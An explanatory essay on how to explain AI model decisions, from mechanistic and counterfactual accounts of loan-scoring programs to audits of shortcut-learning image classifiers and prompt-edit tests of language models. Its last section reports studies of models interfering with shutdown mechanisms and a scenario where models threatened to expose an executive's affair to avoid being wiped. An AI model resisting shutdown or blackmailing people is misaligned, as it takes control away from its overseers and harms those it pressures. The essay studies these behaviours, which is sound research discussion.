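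Single neurons often make poor parts for a mechanistic explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Rabiza describes how Anthropic researchers broke down the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 patterns. Many patterns matched a recognisable subject, such as DNA sequences or legal language, and a human judge found them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

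A strict mechanist might object that an artificial neuron isn't a physical part, since most computers simulate a network through operations on tables of numbers. Rabiza replies that the description of a network can count as a sketch of a mechanism, with the physical details left out, as long as a machine can carry it out. That seems right for explaining decisions, because the applicant may care whether the program read her postcode before her income but not which transistors it used.

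Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, doubts that philosophers' models of scientific explanation fit neural networks. He argues that an explanation has to be true, but many different sets of weights can give the same outputs, so nobody can verify which set produced a given output. This is a problem for the auditor, but the bank can read its own model's weights. Páez's stronger point is that someone who sees every weight may still be unable to relate them to the original inputs. He proposes that people aim for understanding instead, and measure it by how successfully they can use the system. By that standard, an applicant who can predict how the bank would respond to any change in her circumstances understands its model well, yet she still doesn't know which check led to her refusal.

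### Explanations that ignore the implementation

Some researchers think two models that give the same output for every input should get the same explanation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan make this one of their axioms for attribution methods, which divide the credit for a model's output among its input features. They call it implementation invariance. They reason that crediting an input for an output is a claim about inputs and outputs, not about the implementation. Training might also arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and they think an explanation shouldn't depend on which.

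Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input and moves in a straight line to the actual one. The credit for a feature is the total change in that feature multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to it along the way:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of f in feature i between b and x

At the bank that scores people by 2 × income + savings, the slopes are always 2 for income and 1 for savings. For an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20, and a baseline of zero for both, income gets 30 × 2 = 60 points and savings get 20 × 1 = 20, which add up to her score of 80. The copying network holds income and savings separately, and the summing network holds income plus savings in one unit, but both get the same attributions because they have the same slopes.

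Methods that pass credit back through a network's layers can break the axiom. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation divides each unit's credit in proportion to the positive contributions the unit received. In the copying network, income again gets 60 points and savings 20. In the summing network, only the unit that holds income plus savings contributes positively to the score, so it gets all 80 points. The method then splits them 30 to 20, so income gets 48 and savings 32. An applicant who received these figures would learn something about the network's internal arrangement, but she would probably mistake it for information about how much her savings counted.

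Her case makes the axiom look sensible, and black-box counterfactuals satisfy it automatically because they depend only on outputs. By this standard, it is a strength that they are the same for different mechanisms with the same outputs, although mechanists object to this.

The postcode bank shows a drawback of the axiom. If each check is 1 when the applicant passes and 0 when she fails, the bank's decision is the product of the two numbers, with 1 meaning approval. With someone who passes both checks as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns half the blame for the refusal to the postcode and half to the income. This is a fair summary of the function, in which the two checks have equal roles. But it is wrong as an account of how the postcode-first program handled the application, because that program never read her income.

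In 1982 the psychologist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them, they are the function the system computes, the algorithm it uses to compute that function, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. The two postcode programs compute the same function with different algorithms. Sundararajan and colleagues set aside both the algorithm and the hardware, whereas a mechanist can set aside the hardware and still require an explanation to describe the algorithm.

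### Why the balloon popped

Some mechanists think their dispute with interventionists comes largely from confusing the question of why an event happened with the question of why a regularity holds. In an example from Siegel and Craver's *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, helps explain why the balloon popped, because it shows how the volume would have differed at another temperature. But the law only describes more exactly how gases expand when heated, and explaining why they do requires mentioning molecules.

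Siegel and Craver call an explanation etiological if it describes what brought about an event, and constitutive if it describes the parts that underlie a capacity or regularity. They add that mechanists such as Craver accept Woodward's account of causes and so have no reason to deny that the gas law helps explain the popping.

Medicine often explains outcomes without knowing the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomised trial that shows that a drug causes recovery but not how it does so. Doctors can reasonably say that a patient recovered because of the drug, even if pharmacologists don't yet understand how it works.

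The distinction also settles much of the disagreement about counterfactuals. If an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, the bank can truthfully answer that her income was too low given her savings. That answer is true whether the bank's computer adds, subtracts or looks up the decision in a table. An engineer who asks how the computer gets from the application to the decision is asking a different question, and needs to know which of these it does. Implementation invariance is therefore a reasonable requirement for the applicant's explanation, but it would rule out the one the engineer needs.

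### Postcode or income?

The reply is less successful with the applicant at the postcode bank, who asks which of her two failings led to the refusal. An answer in terms of inputs isn't enough for her, because what she wants to know about happened between the input and the output. Such an answer ought to be enough, since her question, like the one about the popping balloon, is about what caused one event, not how the bank's program works in general.

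Suppose that Anna's brother was about to stick a pin in the balloon when the heat burst it. The balloon would have popped even if Anna had left the hairdryer off, but the heat still caused it to pop. Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause produces an effect before another that would have produced it can act. In the postcode-first program, the listed postcode pre-empts the low income.

Interventionists can deal with pre-emption by adding variables for the steps in between, roughly as Woodward does in his 2003 book. Here, one variable records whether the postcode check issues a refusal and another records whether the income check does. The bank refuses the loan if either check issues a refusal. In the postcode-first program, the postcode check refuses the applicant and the income check never runs. If we change her postcode to an unlisted one but keep the income check switched off,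 neither check refuses her and she gets the loan, so her postcode was a cause of the refusal. If we instead raise her income to 60 and leave the postcode check as it was, the bank still refuses her, so her income was not a cause.

| | Postcode-first | Income-first | Always both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode check in her case | refuses | never runs | refuses |
| Income check in her case | never runs | refuses | refuses |
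| Unlisted postcode, income check kept as it was | approved | refused | refused |
| Income of 60, postcode check kept as it was | refused | approved | refused |

The auditor can't carry out this test because, when he submits the application with an unlisted postcode, the postcode-first program goes on to check the income and he can't stop it. Someone with access to the program can, and the test is then the same kind of experiment as activation patching in a neural network. Interventionism therefore supports the mechanists' view in this case. Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables, and counterfactual explanations include only the model's inputs and its output, so Baron's list of causes is complete only relative to that set.

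The applicant needs very little of the mechanism, though. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward describes explanations of this kind in biology as combining facts about what makes a difference with facts about where and when things happen. The applicant has most of the facts about what makes a difference and needs only to know which check came first. An accurate entry in the bank's records, such as "refused at postcode check", would be enough.

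An account of explanation can leave out unnecessary detail and still include how a decision was actually made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such account, proposed by the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why a window shattered, Strevens starts from everything that influenced the shattering and removes whatever isn't needed to deduce that it happened, such as the facts that settled exactly how the glass broke. But the deduction also has to mirror the actual causal process. For the postcode-first program, one can deduce the refusal from the applicant's low income and the bank's rule about low incomes. That deduction is valid, like the one about John Jones and his pills, but it doesn't mirror anything the program did with her application. On Strevens's account, the explanation therefore includes her postcode but not her income.

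The question of which feature was the real reason for her refusal sometimes has no answer, as when the program always makes both checks. A neural network might make no separate checks and instead combine the two features in one score, so that a listed postcode and a low income both pull her below the threshold. She could still ask how much each contributed, and integrated gradients would give one defensible division, but it would be a mistake to ask which one was the real reason. Finding out whether that question makes sense for a given model requires looking at how the model handles the two features.

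## Can counterfactuals show that a model relies on a spurious feature?

A counterfactual can show that a model's output depends on some feature near a particular input. A bank may want to know more than that, if it worries that its model has learned to judge people by something irrelevant. Researchers call an input feature spurious when it goes with the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.)

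Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank's model would have approved an applicant if she had owned a newer phone. The bank may find that absurd, but if it were selling phone insurance, the same dependence would be proper and the queries would give the same results. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious signal as one with "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data, and say that only subject expertise can settle which signals are spurious. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, biologists class ovarian follicles as immature or growing by counting the layers of cells around them. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier may go by size. Relying on size is a mistake because of a fact about biology, which nobody could learn by querying the classifier.

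### Income or phone?

Suppose that every past customer with an income of at least 40 owned the latest phone, and everyone with less owned an older one. An income model approves people who earn at least 40. A phone model approves people who own the latest phone. The two models agree about every past customer, but they are different functions:

| Application | In the data? | Income model | Phone model |
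|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30, older phone | yes | refused | refused |
| Income 40, latest phone | yes | approved | approved |
| Income 40, older phone | never | approved | refused |
| Income 30, latest phone | never | refused | approved |

Many methods look only for realistic counterfactuals, meaning inputs that resemble the data. For an applicant with an income of 30 and an older phone, such a method returns an income of 40 and the latest phone whichever model the bank uses, because nobody in the data has only the higher income or only the latest phone. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' check would show which change was unnecessary, but it requires submitting applications with only one of the two changes, which these methods exclude as unrealistic.

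An unrestricted search returns an income of 40 with the older phone for the income model, and an income of 30 with the latest phone for the phone model. It changes only the feature that each model uses, as long as the distance measure counts an extra change as extra distance. However, no customer has ever had either combination. Delzer and Bender warn that networks behave very unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, and training never rewarded either model for its answer to such an applicant.

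How much that matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the phone maker halves its prices, people with low incomes will soon apply with the latest phone, and the phone model will approve them all. An auditor who wants to predict this needs the unrealistic query. The query is less useful for learning how past decisions were made. A program could go by income when an applicant's income and phone match in the usual way, and by phone when they don't. It would give the same answer as the phone model to every possible application, yet it would have used income to decide every past customer's case.

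Several suspect features can occur together in text too. *UNMASK* (2026) examines classifiers that predict whether one sentence contradicts another. In one pair, the first sentence states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the second that neither may. The contradiction is real, but the sentences also contain opposite absolute words, a pattern that signals a contradiction with 83 per cent precision. The rewritten version keeps the contradiction but removes this pattern and three others, including the negation in the second sentence. If the classifier changed its answer, an auditor would know that it had relied on wording, but not which of the four patterns had mattered.

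### Changes that nobody can see

An image classifier treats the brightness of each pixel as a feature, so an unrestricted search can change any pixel by any amount. Suppose a grey picture has 256 × 256 pixels, or 65,536 in all, with 255 steps of brightness between black and white. Suppose also that moving any pixel one step in the right direction raises the classifier's score by one point, and that the score must rise by 65,536 points to change the answer.

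Moving every pixel by one step is enough to change the prediction, and nobody would notice it. Making the change within a 40 × 40 pixel patch takes about 41 steps per pixel, which is easy to see. The straight-line distance is √65,536 = 256 for the invisible change and about 41 × 40 = 1,640 for the patch, so the nearest counterfactual is the invisible one.

Researchers call an input with such a change an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out that adversarial attacks and counterfactual searches both aim to alter a prediction with as small a change as possible. Its method starts from an attack and holds the spurious parts of the image fixed. That may produce a more sensible picture, but it would hide a shortcut from an auditor looking for one.

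Delzer and Bender say that an adversarial example gives no information about the concepts a model relies on. That is true only of concepts people would recognise. Earlier researchers altered images in this way, labelled them with the wrong class that the classifier now gave them, and trained new classifiers on them. The new classifiers sorted unaltered images correctly, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that go with each class. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, did the same with realistic counterfactuals. Their classifiers were also accurate, and relied much less on spurious correlations.

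### Whose habits are in the picture?

To get changes that people can see, researchers usually use a generator, a second network that has learned to produce images like its training data. They search by adjusting the generator's settings instead of individual pixels, so the result looks like a real photograph or scan.

But two networks have shaped the image, the classifier and the generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that "the explanation of one black-box model is produced by another". If the altered scan shows a darker patch, the patch may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the patterns the generator learned from its training scans, or an artifact of the search. A generator trained on the bank's customers would have the same problem. Its training data would include no one with a high income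 and an older phone, so it would tend to change both features even if the classifier used only one.

Kelly and colleagues tested two generators on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had judged free of disease. One was a GAN, a generator that learns by trying to fool another network into accepting its images as real. The classifier usually gave the GAN's altered brain scans the intended diagnosis, but each altered scan differed more from its original, pixel by pixel, than 99 per cent of pairs of scans in the collection differ from each other. The altered scans were also much more alike than the originals. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned to turn every scan into nearly the same picture. They add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse, so even here they could not fully separate the GAN's contribution from the classifier's.

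Their alternative does without a generator:

1. Among the images that the classifier judges to be diseased, find the one most like the patient's.
2. By masking parts of that image and querying the classifier, find a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the patient's image, and shift its pixels step by step towards the values found in step 2 until the classifier's answer changes. If it never does, try a larger rectangle.

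At the stricter distance limits, this changed the answer for 85 per cent of the brain scans and 67 per cent of the skin images, more than either generator did. The altered images can look unlike anything a doctor has seen. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, including whether a harmless smudge changes its diagnosis, and not to simulate disease. This is the unrestricted answer to the income and phone problem, and it has the same weakness, since the classifier may never encounter such a smudge in a hospital. The method also has its own biases, because every change comes from the images in its reference collection. The experiments measured how often the answer changed and how far the image moved, but left for later work whether clinicians learn anything true from the pictures.

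### What people made of explanations in 2022

Two 2022 studies tested whether people could use explanations to find a model's bias. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs is set inwards or outwards. When the legs were in between, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped the classifier. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the type of animal, but the background colour did not.

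They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw 50 images sorted by the classifier's prediction. Another saw rows of counterfactuals in which an animal gradually changed from one type to the other. Both groups then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Attribute | Images with predictions | Counterfactuals |
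|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Animal colour | 59.2 | 82.3 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to spot, but also led some to suspect the background. The background shifted slightly in the counterfactuals, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing the change took it to be relevant. This happened even though no outside generator was involved. The classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal features to an image, so an auditor without access to the model's internals could not have made these counterfactuals.

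Those 12 people had some basis for their answer. When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the classifier's prediction flipped for 2.6 per cent of images, compared with 3.9 per cent for block shape. Sixt and colleagues treated the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. A true counterfactual can therefore involve a feature that the model does not systematically rely on, and it takes many images to find this out.

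Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight important pixels, measure sensitivity to a named concept, or list the most influential training images, but they did not test counterfactuals. The models had learned to use a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. When 200 people judged whether a model for recognising dog breeds was fit for use, only those who used the concept method and had been warned about spurious signals conclusively rejected the biased models.

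Adebayo and colleagues themselves used a counterfactual test to establish whether a model was biased. They added the tag, stripes or blur to images that lacked it and counted how often the answer switched to the class associated with the signal. They called the model spurious if the rate was above 85 per cent, and normal if it was below 10 per cent for every signal. The test works well for someone who already knows which signal to add, but their uninformed participants did not.

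Later user studies have mostly left that gap open. For example, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a two-day study in which 41 people considered counterfactuals for credit applications. The study examined how they judged and chose between the suggested changes, but not whether they could detect a biased lender.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

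Since 2022, researchers have also checked counterfactuals against biases they deliberately introduced. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) make a counterfactual for one classifier and run other classifiers on it. If altering an image to lower a smile classifier's output also lowers an arched-eyebrow classifier's output, the two classifiers may be using the same features. The researchers measure this by dividing the change in the second classifier's output by the change in the first's.

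For one face, the ratio for smiling and eyebrows was 0.01. Adding 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's output to the smile classifier's created a biased smile classifier, and the ratio rose to 0.97. The eyebrows also visibly changed in the new counterfactual. The generator was the same both times, so the difference came from the classifier.

Cohen and colleagues' results on unaltered classifiers are harder to interpret. Being male and having a big nose were correlated in the training labels but showed little connection in the counterfactuals, so the classifier apparently did not exploit the correlation. Pointy noses and smiling were only weakly related in the labels but strongly related in the counterfactuals. They attribute this to the classifier, but the generator could equally have linked the two. They call the classifiers black boxes, but their search needs the classifier's gradients as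 well as its outputs.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues audited chest X-ray classifiers and needed only the classifiers' outputs to do it. The classifiers were trained to detect fluid around the lungs. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the direction depends on the equipment and is not itself a sign of fluid. The researchers chose training images so that fluid was associated with the back-to-front view to ten different degrees, numbered from 0.50 to 0.95. At the lowest level, 9.9 per cent of front-to-back images and 17.9 per cent of back-to-front images showed fluid. At the highest, 0.6 and 81 per cent did.

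A generator then redrew each test image as if from the other direction. This is counterfactual probing, or deliberately changing one part of an input and comparing the outputs. The classifier changed its answer on 11 per cent of images at the lowest level of bias, rising to 47 per cent at the highest. The problem would have been much harder to spot with an ordinary test. On real X-rays with the same bias as the training images, the chance that a classifier scored an image with fluid above one without it stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels of bias.

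Xing and colleagues also flipped the original images, shifted them slightly and altered their colours, and the rate at which answers changed stayed flat as the bias grew. This rules out that biased classifiers were more sensitive to any disturbance. But the control images never passed through the generator, so the biased classifiers could still have been more sensitive to traces it left.

The generator was imperfect. When Xing and colleagues checked their generating method, a separate classifier gave the original reading for fluid in only 73 per cent of images after a change of view. Some of those failures may be the separate classifier's own errors. Others may have a similar cause to the phone example, since patients with a lot of fluid often can't stand and so get front-to-back X-rays lying down. A generator that learned from such patients might change the fluid when asked to change the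 view. The 11 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret, especially as the lowest level still contained some bias. The rise to 47 per cent is much stronger evidence, because the generator stayed the same and only the classifiers' training data changed.

In a separate experiment, Xing and colleagues expanded the training data with X-rays whose view had been changed. At the strongest bias, this cut the share of answers that changed from 59 to 11.5 per cent without reducing accuracy on real images. They used different generators for the added images and the audit, so that a classifier could not pass by learning patterns specific to one generator.

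### A judge who has never heard of the watermark

The X-ray audit worked because the auditors already suspected that the view was the shortcut. Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study includes a method that does not require guessing the shortcut in advance. They set up four tasks in two versions each, and also used the follicle images unaltered. In one task, a classifier had to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling ones. In another, it had to detect cancer in tissue from two hospitals whose images differed in colour.

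Each of the eight constructed sets had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for choosing between versions of a model. A group of images that broke the pattern, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, had eight examples in the training images and two in the other 200. A classifier that judged the brightness of a small square scored 97.5 per cent on images with the usual pattern, but 51.1 per cent, little better than guessing, when every combination of square and background was equally common.

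Delzer and Bender then compared five ways of repairing the classifiers. Four of them need labels that show which images contain the shortcut. The counterfactual method works differently:

1. Make four counterfactuals for each image, using a generator and a smoothed copy of the classifier, so that the search is less likely to end in an adversarial change.
2. Ask a teacher who can do the task properly whether each altered image really belongs to the new class.
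3. If the teacher disagrees with the classifier, give the altered image its original label and add it to the training data.
4. Retrain the last layer of the classifier.

If only the watermark has changed but the classifier now calls the face smiling, the teacher will reject the counterfactual. She still needs outside knowledge of the task, in this case what a smile is, but she doesn't need to have thought of watermarks as a possible shortcut.

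The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, when the other methods received perfect labels:

| Task | Unrepaired | Best other method | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, version 1 | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Square, version 2 | 68.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, version 1 | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, version 2 | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, version 1 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
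| Blond hair, version 2 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer, version 1 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, version 2 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

The counterfactual method came first in six of the nine cases and second in two more. This result calls for some caution because Bender also led the work that introduced the method. The teacher was another classifier, trained on data without the bias, and a tired human expert might do worse. The ranking is only indirect evidence that the counterfactuals exposed the shortcut, because any image that the classifier gets wrong and the teacher gets right is useful for retraining.

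The method did not help on the second version of the cancer task, where accuracy for the worst-performing group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender also found it hard to choose between repaired models when they had only two images from a group to test them on, since one lucky guess raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

The rival methods fared worse without perfect labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain labels by sorting images by which pixels had mattered to the classifier, but got usable ones in only five of the nine cases. For blond hair, the planted shortcut was the person's sex, but the images kept falling into groups by background colour. Delzer and Bender suspected that background colour correlated by chance with hair colour in their small sample, which would make it a second, unplanted shortcut. They could not check this because they had no labels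 for background colour.

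## What do edited prompts show about a language model's reasons?

The X-ray classifiers gave each picture one answer, so the auditors could count how often it changed when they redrew the picture. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it may give different answers to the same prompt (the text it receives). One changed answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change. A tester has to compare many answers to the original prompt with many answers to the edited one.

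Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications written as letters, and a tester wants to know whether its decisions depend on income. The test has four steps:

1. Submit the letter 100 times and count the approvals.
2. Raise the income, leave every other word alone, and submit the new letter 100 times.
3. Reword the original letter without changing its meaning, altering about as much text as in step 2, and submit that 100 times.
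4. Compare the effect of the higher income with the effect of the rewording.

Suppose a tester gives a model three versions of a letter, each the same number of times. If the model approves the original 20 times, a version with a higher income 70 times and a reworded version 25 times, income clearly affects its decisions. If the counts are 20, 27 and 25, the tester has mostly learned that the model is sensitive to wording.

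*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used edits like these to investigate thousands of odd answers that models gave to ordinary prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed a and b, it made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. The names "multiplier" and "offset" also suppressed the mistake, while "upper" and "lower" triggered it. So the error came from names that suggest a range, not from the wording in general.

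These edits show that the names made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues also claim that Gemma relied on the names instead of tracing the arithmetic, but the edits don't show this. The counts would have been the same if Gemma had done the arithmetic correctly and the names had then overridden the result. The paper defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation.

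### How much does any edit change?

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show what can go wrong without the rewording in step 3. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer to 14.1 per cent, a difference of about seven questions. Without that comparison, the first result would look like evidence of gender bias.

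Changing a patient's gender in a text requires changing words, so each edit changes both the fact and the wording. Statisticians call the assumption that every way of making a change has the same effect "treatment variation irrelevance". It may not hold here, because replacing "male" with "female" once could have a different effect from swapping every pronoun.

A model can also change its answer more often when more of the prompt is reworded. A small Llama model changed its answer to one triage question 6 per cent of the time when Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5 per cent of a medical case, and 14 per cent of the time when they paraphrased 60 per cent. A fair control therefore has to alter about as much text as the edit being tested.

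Some testers control only for randomness, by submitting the unchanged prompt repeatedly and checking that the edit changes the answers by more than they already vary. Yang and colleagues applied this test to an earlier study that reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models' triage decisions. The edit's effect exceeded random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but it also exceeded the effect of a matched paraphrase in only two of those 14.

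The stricter control can still detect a real effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of the two Llama models 87 and 96 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the control may be too strict in some cases, because paraphrasing a medical case can shift its emphasis and so change the answer for good reason. If swapping the gender changes answers no more often than paraphrasing does, that doesn't prove that gender has no effect.

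Counting changed answers can also miss a bias with a consistent direction. In another test, models classified people as professors or nurses from short biographies. Making the subject female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to cut the probability from 50 to about 38 per cent if the model had been evenly split. But its scores were typically many units from the boundary, so the swap changed only 0.7 per cent more answers than a paraphrase did, even though the bias affected nearly every biography. Yang and colleagues found the bias because they could read the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

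### A suggestion that the reasoning rarely mentions

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text might show what influenced the answer. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, using posts about personal conflicts in which an online community had judged whether the poster was in the wrong. They asked two models for a verdict, with and without an added sentence in which the user says the poster is probably in the wrong.

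| | Gemma-4-E4B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Reasoning that acknowledges the suggestion | at least 4 of 500 | at least 113 of 500 |

The acknowledgement figures are minimums because Im and colleagues searched for words such as "user" and "suggested" and then checked the matches by hand, so they would have missed any acknowledgement worded differently.

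The edit alone shows that the models' answers depended on the suggestion, and that someone reading the reasoning often wouldn't have known this, but it doesn't show which answers the suggestion changed. A fall of 3.6 points could mean that the suggestion made 3.6 per cent of the answers wrong, or that it made 10 per cent wrong and corrected 6.4 per cent. Where Gemma's reasoning didn't mention the suggestion, most of the answers would probably have been the same without it, and in those cases the reasoning left out nothing that affected the answer. The control prompt left out the suggestion without replacing it, so adding even a harmless sentence might have caused some of the smaller fall, though it is less likely to explain a fall of almost ten points.

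To find where the suggestion's influence travels inside the models, Im and colleagues kept a written response fixed and compared the probabilities for each next word with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small add-on network to alter the model's internal activations so that a run without the suggestion would resemble a run with it, and vice versa. The most influential alterations were often at the question and at line breaks, indentation and punctuation.

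That gave them a hypothesis, which they tested on the unmodified models by activation patching, copying activations from one run into the other. Patching the question and the "filler" positions together closed 16.2 per cent of the gap between the two sets of probabilities in Gemma and 19.3 per cent in the DeepSeek model. Patching the same number of random positions closed about an eighth to a half as much. The filler mattered more in Gemma, and the question mattered more in the DeepSeek model. In one example, removing the suggestion's influence at these positions made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was in the wrong, and less likely to write "choose".

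The patches show that part of the influence of the user's opinion passes through positions with no visible text, such as line breaks, which more edits to the prompt could not have revealed. But they leave about four fifths of the gap unexplained, and they show where the influence passes without showing what form it takes. A line break might carry a record of the user's opinion, or the opinion might already have produced a leaning towards a verdict, which the line break carries.

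### Why do some models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language models had interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down while they were working on a task. Others asked whether the models were trying to survive, and researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out by editing the instructions.

When the prompt warned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that a shutdown might come and asked it to comply, it did so immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. It complied every time when the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, even if the prompt added that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it. It also complied every time when the researchers kept the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the task was finished. Two OpenAI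 models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in these last three versions. The researchers concluded that the models had been trying to finish their task, and that the original prompt had left them unsure which instruction took priority.

How much each edit shows about motive is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a model resists if the pull of its unfinished task plus the pull of its own survival is greater than the pull of the shutdown instruction. The ordinary instruction has a strength of 4 and the clear one a strength of 12, and the threat of wiping doubles the pull of survival. Three imaginary models would then behave as follows:

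| Version of the prompt | Task 5, survival 0 | Task 5, survival 1 | Task 0, survival 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | resists | resists | resists |
| Clear instruction | complies | complies | complies |
| Clear instruction and threat of wiping | complies | complies | complies |
| Ordinary instruction, task finished | complies | complies | resists |

The clear instruction got most of the attention, but it would stop the resistance in all three cases, so it rules out only a survival drive strong enough to override clear orders. Asking for the shutdown after the task is better evidence, because it removes the motive to finish the task and leaves any survival motive in place. The real models complied, so survival can't have been the whole explanation. None of the edits separates a model that cares only about its task from one that also has a weak preference for staying on. The Google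 DeepMind researchers accept this, and say only that the experiment is too noisy to measure such a preference. Raising the stakes after the task is finished would be a more sensitive test, since the model would no longer have the task as a reason to resist.

The models may also have thought the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the runs in which it had no advance warning and did not comply. Telling a model that shutdown takes priority clarifies which instruction to follow and also tells it that the notice is not a trick. If its behaviour then changes, the edit does not show which of the two mattered.

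Palisade replied that it had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and agreed that the models resisted largely to complete their tasks. It disputed that clear wording solves the problem, because some models it tested still resisted when given the same instruction. It also argued that a tester who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain when the behaviour occurs. This is a fair warning about both sides' experiments, since a long enough search can also find prompts that produce a behaviour.

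*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models varied widely, and their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. They were consistently less likely to obey it when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. Unclear wording can hardly explain all of that interference, though a strong tendency to finish the task still could. In a small replication published by BlueDot, clear instructions eliminated resistance in o4-mini, but the report cautions that it might re-emerge.

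Both sides therefore accept the task explanation, but it covers two possibilities with different consequences. A model might work out that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off, and protect itself for that reason. Or it might have learned to remove whatever blocks a task, without reasoning about itself. The edits so far fit both. A tester could replace the shutdown with an obstacle that doesn't affect the model, such as a warning that someone is about to delete the questions. If models interfered just as often, we could explain the interference without assuming that they care about their own continuation.

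*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in two other studies of self-preservation. It concludes that their artificial, high-pressure scenarios can't yet show whether models preserve themselves as a means to some goal or follow simpler patterns that the scenario triggers. In one study, an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that the company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Some wrote in their reasoning that their survival came first, which looks like an admission of their motive.

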